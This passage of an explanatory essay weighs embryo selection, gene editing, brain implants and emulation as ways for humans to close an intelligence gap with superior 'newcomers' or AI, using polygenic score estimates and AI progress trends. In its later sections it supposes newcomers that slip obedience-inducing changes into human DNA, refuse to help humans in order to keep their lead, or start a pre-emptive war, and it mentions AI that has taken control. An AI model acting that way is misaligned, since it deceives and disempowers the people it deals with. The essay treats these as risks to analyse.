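Scores also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. A score may pick up variants that are common in families with more money or education, which helps to predict differences between families but not between embryos with the same parents. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,306 pairs of non-identical British twins. Within pairs, the scores kept only about half of their predictive power for cognitive and educational traits. If a score predicts 11 percent of the variance among strangers, the formula gives a gain of 5.4 points from ten embryos, but halving the correlation reduces the gain to 2.7 points.

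Companies that sell these tests therefore check their scores on siblings, as Alexander explains in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. One new commercial score predicts 16.4 percent of the variance on a 13-question reasoning test, and the correlation is 88 percent as strong among siblings. That implies a gain of about 5.8 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. The score's developers argue that such a short test measures intelligence poorly, so the score must predict real ability better than it predicts test results. Correcting for this raises the estimated gain to about 7.4 points. The correction is standard, but outsiders cannot check the score itself because the company keeps its method secret. The score is also less accurate for people without European ancestry.

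A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points, even with the best possible polygenic score for common variants. The company's figure is almost the same before the correction for the short test.

Parents in the United States can already buy such predictions. Nucleus Genomics, a start-up, projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If this is the gap between the lowest and highest embryos, the gain over a random choice is half that, or about 7 points. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that the company also screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

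### Seven generations against 200 points

Two hundred years is about seven human generations. People selected as embryos pass their genetic gains on to their children, so the gains add up if every generation selects embryos again.

| Assumption about the score | Gain per generation with ten embryos | Gain after seven generations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts half of the variance | 11.5 | 80 |
| Predicts a third of the variance | 9 | 63 |
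| New commercial score, corrected for the short test | 7.4 | 52 |
| New commercial score, uncorrected | 5.8 | 41 |
| Score of 2019 | 3 | 21 |
| Predicts 11 percent among strangers, with half the correlation in siblings | 2.7 | 19 |

Dynomight's aliens are 200 points above the human average. Even at the rate in the most generous row, enhancement would close only 40 percent of that gap in the time Heilman allows. Closing all of it would take about 17 generations, or five hundred years. At the rate of the uncorrected commercial score, it would take nearly a thousand years.

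The top row also requires every couple in the world to use IVF, get ten healthy embryos and choose by intelligence alone, in every generation. Branwen doubts that more than about 10 percent of Americans would ever use IVF for this purpose. If a tenth of parents select and their children marry at random, the average rises by a tenth as much, or 8 points in two centuries. Older women also produce fewer embryos, and the procedure is expensive and uncomfortable.

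Most parents who can select embryos for intelligence also consider health and other traits rather than simply picking the highest predicted IQ, according to Jonathan Anomaly, whom Russell Warne interviewed in *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*. If parents give equal weight to k unrelated traits, the gain in each one falls by a factor of √k, so selecting on four traits halves the gain in IQ. An embryo with a high score may also not be the one most likely to survive.

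Selection could also do harm if variants that raise intelligence have other effects. Carmi Lab mentions a genetic link between higher IQ and the risks of anorexia and autism. The developers of the commercial score found no increase in autistic traits among American children with high scores, and people with high scores had somewhat less heart and metabolic disease. These findings are reassuring about one round of selection but are weak evidence about seven. Pushing a trait far beyond its old range may harm the rest of the body. Chickens bred for fast growth reach about four times the weight of 1950s birds at the same age, and many have leg and heart problems.

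### Where adding up IQ points stops making sense

Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, that half of all copies are the favorable version, and that together the variants explain half of the variance in IQ. If each favorable copy adds a points, then

10,000 × ½ × a² = ½ × 15²,

so a is 0.15. The average person has 10,000 favorable copies out of a possible 20,000. Someone with all 20,000 would therefore be 1,500 points above average.

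Nobody could say what an IQ of 300 would mean, because it is far outside anything a test can measure. The estimates of genetic effects come from studies of ordinary people, and the effects may stop adding up in combinations that have never existed. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain can use only as much energy as the body can supply. People with a calculated gain of 80 points could therefore turn out much less capable than predicted, or capable in unexpected ways.

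Smaller gains are easier to interpret, and they matter most at the top of the IQ range. If everyone gained 5.8 points, roughly three times as many people would have an IQ above 145. Humans would still be far less intelligent than the aliens, but many more of them could do the most difficult research, including research into faster kinds of enhancement.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Most of the five hundred years in the best case go into waiting for children to grow up and have children of their own. Iterated embryo selection would remove that wait. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes the four steps that Shulman and Bostrom described:

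1. Test a group of embryos and choose the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are as large as intended.

If each round of embryo selection added 11.5 IQ points and a laboratory completed two rounds a year, it could in theory gain 200 points in about nine years. The real gain would be smaller, because the embryos become more alike as selection continues, which leaves less variation to select from. The first children would still need two decades to grow up.

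To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need either many initial donors or considerable selection against harmful variants. Shulman and Bostrom expected the resulting children to be less related than usual to the parents who raise them and more related to one another. Branwen points out that crossing the final embryos with the parents' own cells would restore some family resemblance but undo most of the selection.

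No laboratory can yet perform iterated embryo selection. *Iterated embryo selection* identifies the main obstacle as making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists have bred healthy mice from laboratory-grown eggs. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells, but fewer than one in ten of the fertilized eggs developed for six days, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Repeated selection would require the process to work reliably many times in a row.

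Choosing sperm and eggs before fertilization could also produce large gains, but reading a sperm's DNA normally destroys the sperm. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, describes a possible workaround. One precursor cell divides into four sperm, so a laboratory that captured all four could read the DNA of three and infer that of the fourth. As far as Benson-Tilsen knows, this is impractical.

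With all of these methods, researchers would not know how well an attempt had worked until the first children grew up, and faster laboratory work can't remove that delay. If each attempt takes twenty years to judge, two centuries allow only ten successive attempts, and a cautious society would keep the early ones small.

### Editing, implants and brain emulation

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA instead of selecting among embryos. According to *Embryo Editing*, one advantage is that parents can make the same changes to another embryo if the first fails to implant. With selection, they have to settle for a lower score if the best embryo fails.

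Gene editing is poorly suited to raising intelligence because each variant has so little effect. At the 0.15 points per copy calculated above, gaining 15 points would take 100 faultless edits. Editors would also have to know which variants cause the difference. A polygenic score can include a variant that has no effect itself but tends to be inherited with one that does, and editing that variant would achieve nothing. When Branwen compared the methods, editors could make only a few different changes to an embryo at once, and every cut risked damage elsewhere in the genome. Writing a whole genome from scratch would make both selection and editing unnecessary, but Branwen estimated that it would cost about a billion dollars and take decades to develop.

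The first known gene-edited babies were twin girls born in China in 2018. The scientist He Jiankui had tried to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. American start-ups have since raised money to work on embryo editing, mainly to prevent disease.

Brain-computer interfaces could help people who are already adults, so enhancement would not have to wait for a new generation. Implants already let some paralyzed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. In 2023 one such system turned a patient's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. These devices restore lost abilities, but none has made a healthy person better at reasoning. A faster connection to a computer would not by itself help someone understand an idea that is too difficult for them.

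Brain emulation would copy the structure of a person's brain into software detailed enough to think as that person does. Scientists have mapped the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a map of connections does not show how each connection behaves. If emulation worked, it could close much more of the gap than genetic enhancement, because emulated people could run faster than living ones and copy themselves. But these same abilities make AI hard to live beside, so people who remained biological would face a similar difficulty with emulated people, despite their human memories.

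### Help from the newcomers

The newcomers might already know how to enhance humans. Some participants in online discussions of enhancement expect AI to speed up the biological research, so humans could wait for a capable system to solve the problem. Japan caught up with the Western powers partly by hiring foreign experts, and humans could likewise try to get expert help from the newcomers.

If the newcomers told humans which DNA changes would raise intelligence, this would save research time, but the children would still need to grow up. Parents could not check a list of 10,000 changes to their child's DNA, so they would have to trust the newcomers a great deal. Newcomers who wanted obedient neighbors could include changes that made people more cooperative as well as more intelligent, and humans might not notice for a generation.

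Newcomers who wanted to keep their lead would have reason to refuse to help humans enhance themselves, or to help only with changes that didn't threaten that lead. Humans could therefore rely on such help only if they already had good evidence that the newcomers shared their values, in which case catching up would be less urgent.

### Ethical and legal objections

According to Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, professional organizations have called the promises of embryo-selection companies premature and reckless, and scientists disagree. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a prediction should be before companies may sell it, and that companies rarely face consequences for misleading advertising. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of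 breast cancer scores, advises against routine use of polygenic screening on its own, partly because nobody knows its long-term effects on children's health.

Better evidence could answer these objections, but others would remain even if the predictions were perfect. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) worries that parents will treat children as products and be disappointed when they turn out differently than they expected. He also fears stigma against people who have the traits that parents select against. He wants policymakers to consider a ban, perhaps with an exception added later for serious adult-onset diseases.

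Supporters reply that parents already try to give their children advantages, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents have a duty to select the best child they can. Supporters can also point out that a child born from a selected embryo has no obvious complaint, since a different choice would have produced a different child. This second argument is much weaker for editing, which alters an embryo that might have become a person anyway, so a botched edit could leave that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

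Critics also bring up the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which led governments to sterilize people by force and, in Nazi Germany, to murder them. Supporters answer that parents would now make the choice instead of the state. But Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. If most of a child's classmates came from selected embryos, parents who disliked the practice might feel unable to refuse it.

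For now, most parents could not afford to take part. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Governments could pay for everyone, as some do for ordinary IVF, but that would increase the pressure on parents who object.

Laws on selecting and editing embryos differ by country. American parents may select embryos for intelligence, while Britain permits embryo tests only for serious conditions. Most countries with rules on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo forbid it, and the US Congress has barred regulators from considering applications to do it.

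These attitudes could change within two hundred years. In 2004 only 28 percent of Americans approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence, but most Americans also opposed IVF until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and then most came to approve of it. However, people accepted IVF because it gave infertile couples children, and they may not feel the same way about raising a child's IQ by a few points.

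### A moving target

So far the calculation has assumed that the newcomers stand still. Let G be the gap, h the yearly improvement of humans and a the yearly improvement of the newcomers. The gap closes after

T = G / (h − a)

years if h is greater than a, and otherwise it never closes.

Under the most generous assumptions, seven generations of embryo selection would improve humans by 0.4 points a year. At that rate, humans would close a gap of 200 points in about five hundred years if the aliens did not improve. But Dynomight's aliens breed at about the human rate, so they could use embryo selection too, and they would probably be better at it. If they improved by 0.2 points a year, closing the gap would take about a thousand years. If they improved by 0.4, humans would never catch up. Heilman is right only if the aliens have little left to gain or choose not to improve themselves.

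AI improves much faster than any species can through breeding. The evaluator METR measures the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of tasks that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

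If the current trend continued, the length of tasks AI can manage would double about two and a half times during a nine-month pregnancy. If a couple conceived a child when AI could manage 27-hour tasks, it would be able to manage tasks of about 150 hours, almost four working weeks, by the time of the birth. A human generation is long enough for 95 doublings, though the trend is unlikely to last that long. Even if progress were twelve times slower, with a doubling every 3.6 years, the tasks would become more than 200 times longer in one generation.

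Task length and IQ are different measures, so subtracting one rate from the other would be meaningless. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and AI could keep improving at those while remaining weak elsewhere. But AI is still improving on a much shorter time scale than human enhancement. Humans can outpace it only if AI reaches a limit, people stop improving it, or they find a way to enhance adults quickly.

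If AI did reach a limit, humans would have as much time as they needed to close the remaining gap, unless the AI had already taken control. In the meantime, a person working with AI can do far more than one working alone, but this narrows the gap only while the AI works for that person.

### Enhancement before superintelligence

Some people who fear superintelligence want humans to become smarter before anyone builds it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the problem of giving AI the right goals doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable. But they think today's humans are nowhere near solving it and aren't intelligent enough to tell reliably whether they have. This is why researchers are tempted to let AI do the work, although they would then have to judge whether the AI's solution was right.

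In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen aims more specifically for many people whose mental abilities are seven standard deviations above average, a level he expects about one person in a trillion to reach naturally. This would be an IQ of 205, still 95 points below Dynomight's aliens. He thinks going further would add unnecessary risk. In the best case for laboratory selection, a gain of 105 points would take about nine rounds, or four and a half years, and the children would then need two decades to grow up.

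He would welcome weaker methods but generally puts the stronger ones first. He argues in *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* that the hard part is finding a good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all. Once researchers have that reason, they can probably make the method stronger.

Time is the most obvious problem with this plan. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2047, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, expects AI to have overtaken humans by then. Their plan therefore depends on halting AI development for a generation or more, which they also support.

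Critics also worry that smarter people would build dangerous AI sooner. Suppose making AI safe would take forty years of work at the present pace, and building superintelligence would take twenty. If enhanced researchers did both twice as fast, safety would take twenty years and superintelligence ten, so superintelligence would still come first. Enhancement would help only if it sped up safety work more than other AI research, or if more intelligent people were more willing to wait.

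Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer, because their argument is mainly about judgment. A person who can tell a real solution from a false one might refuse to build a system that a less able researcher would consider safe. But many very intelligent people already work on AI and disagree sharply about how dangerous it is, so intelligence alone does not seem to settle the matter. Benson-Tilsen takes the worry seriously and asks in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) whether enhancement would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely. He expects it to help on the whole but invites others to change his mind.

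Other critics think that vastly more intelligent people would themselves be dangerous. Developers can copy an AI, test it thousands of times and change what it has learned, but nobody knows how to do this with a person, and trying would be deeply wrong. The main reply is that enhanced people would start with human instincts and a human upbringing, which AI lacks. This is convincing for someone of IQ 160, since such people already exist and are not noticeably more dangerous than other people. For someone of IQ 205 it is a guess, and Benson-Tilsen himself discusses how a greatly amplified mind might drift from its original values.

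### Whether a smaller gap would be safer

Humans could benefit from narrowing the gap long before they closed it. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so people who could never invent what the newcomers invent might still learn to check a contract, follow a proof or notice that a test result looked wrong. They would also be harder to replace at work, which would give the newcomers a reason to keep dealing with them for longer.

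But narrowing the gap would also shift power, this time away from the newcomers. If they expected humans to catch up, they might prefer to fight while they still had the advantage. Suppose their chance of winning a war would fall from 95 to 50 percent in a single period, and that costs and patience are the same as in the main example of the commitment problem. Fighting now would be worth 0.85 to them and the best credible peace only 0.62, so they would fight. If humans took twenty periods to catch up, peace would be worth slightly more than fighting.

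Slow enhancement is less provocative than a sudden leap. Seven generations of embryo selection would give both sides time to adjust, while a secret program that produced thousands of brilliant adults at once might frighten even friendly newcomers. This is a problem for Heilman's timetable, because the methods fast enough to close the gap in two centuries are also the most likely to start a conflict.

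The danger of enhancing human intelligence depends on how the newcomers see humans. They would have no reason to fear an equal if they wanted nothing that humans have, but if they already expected to take what they wanted eventually, a smarter humanity would be an obstacle to remove. Humans would be in a similar position if chimpanzees were becoming more intelligent every year. Some people would be delighted, and others would worry about what the chimpanzees might do.

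Enhanced people might also want different things from everyone else. Suppose a tenth of families selected embryos for seven generations and their descendants married only one another. With the most generous score, the group would be 80 points above the rest of humanity, and a typical member would outscore all but about one in 20 million people outside it. The other nine tenths would be as far behind the newcomers as before, and they would now be far behind the enhanced group too.

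Enhanced humans might use their abilities to protect everyone, as doctors and engineers do now. They would have ordinary human relatives and would still need clean air, food and a livable planet. But they might also find the newcomers more useful as partners than their neighbors, as the Tlaxcalans did when they allied with Cortés against the Aztecs. Family ties would be less likely to prevent this if the enhanced humans came from repeated selection in a laboratory and were less closely related to the families who raised them.

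Giving everyone access to enhancement at the same time would keep people's abilities and interests closer together. With present technology, though, this would require IVF for about 130 million births a year, and the gap with the more intelligent species would still take centuries to close.
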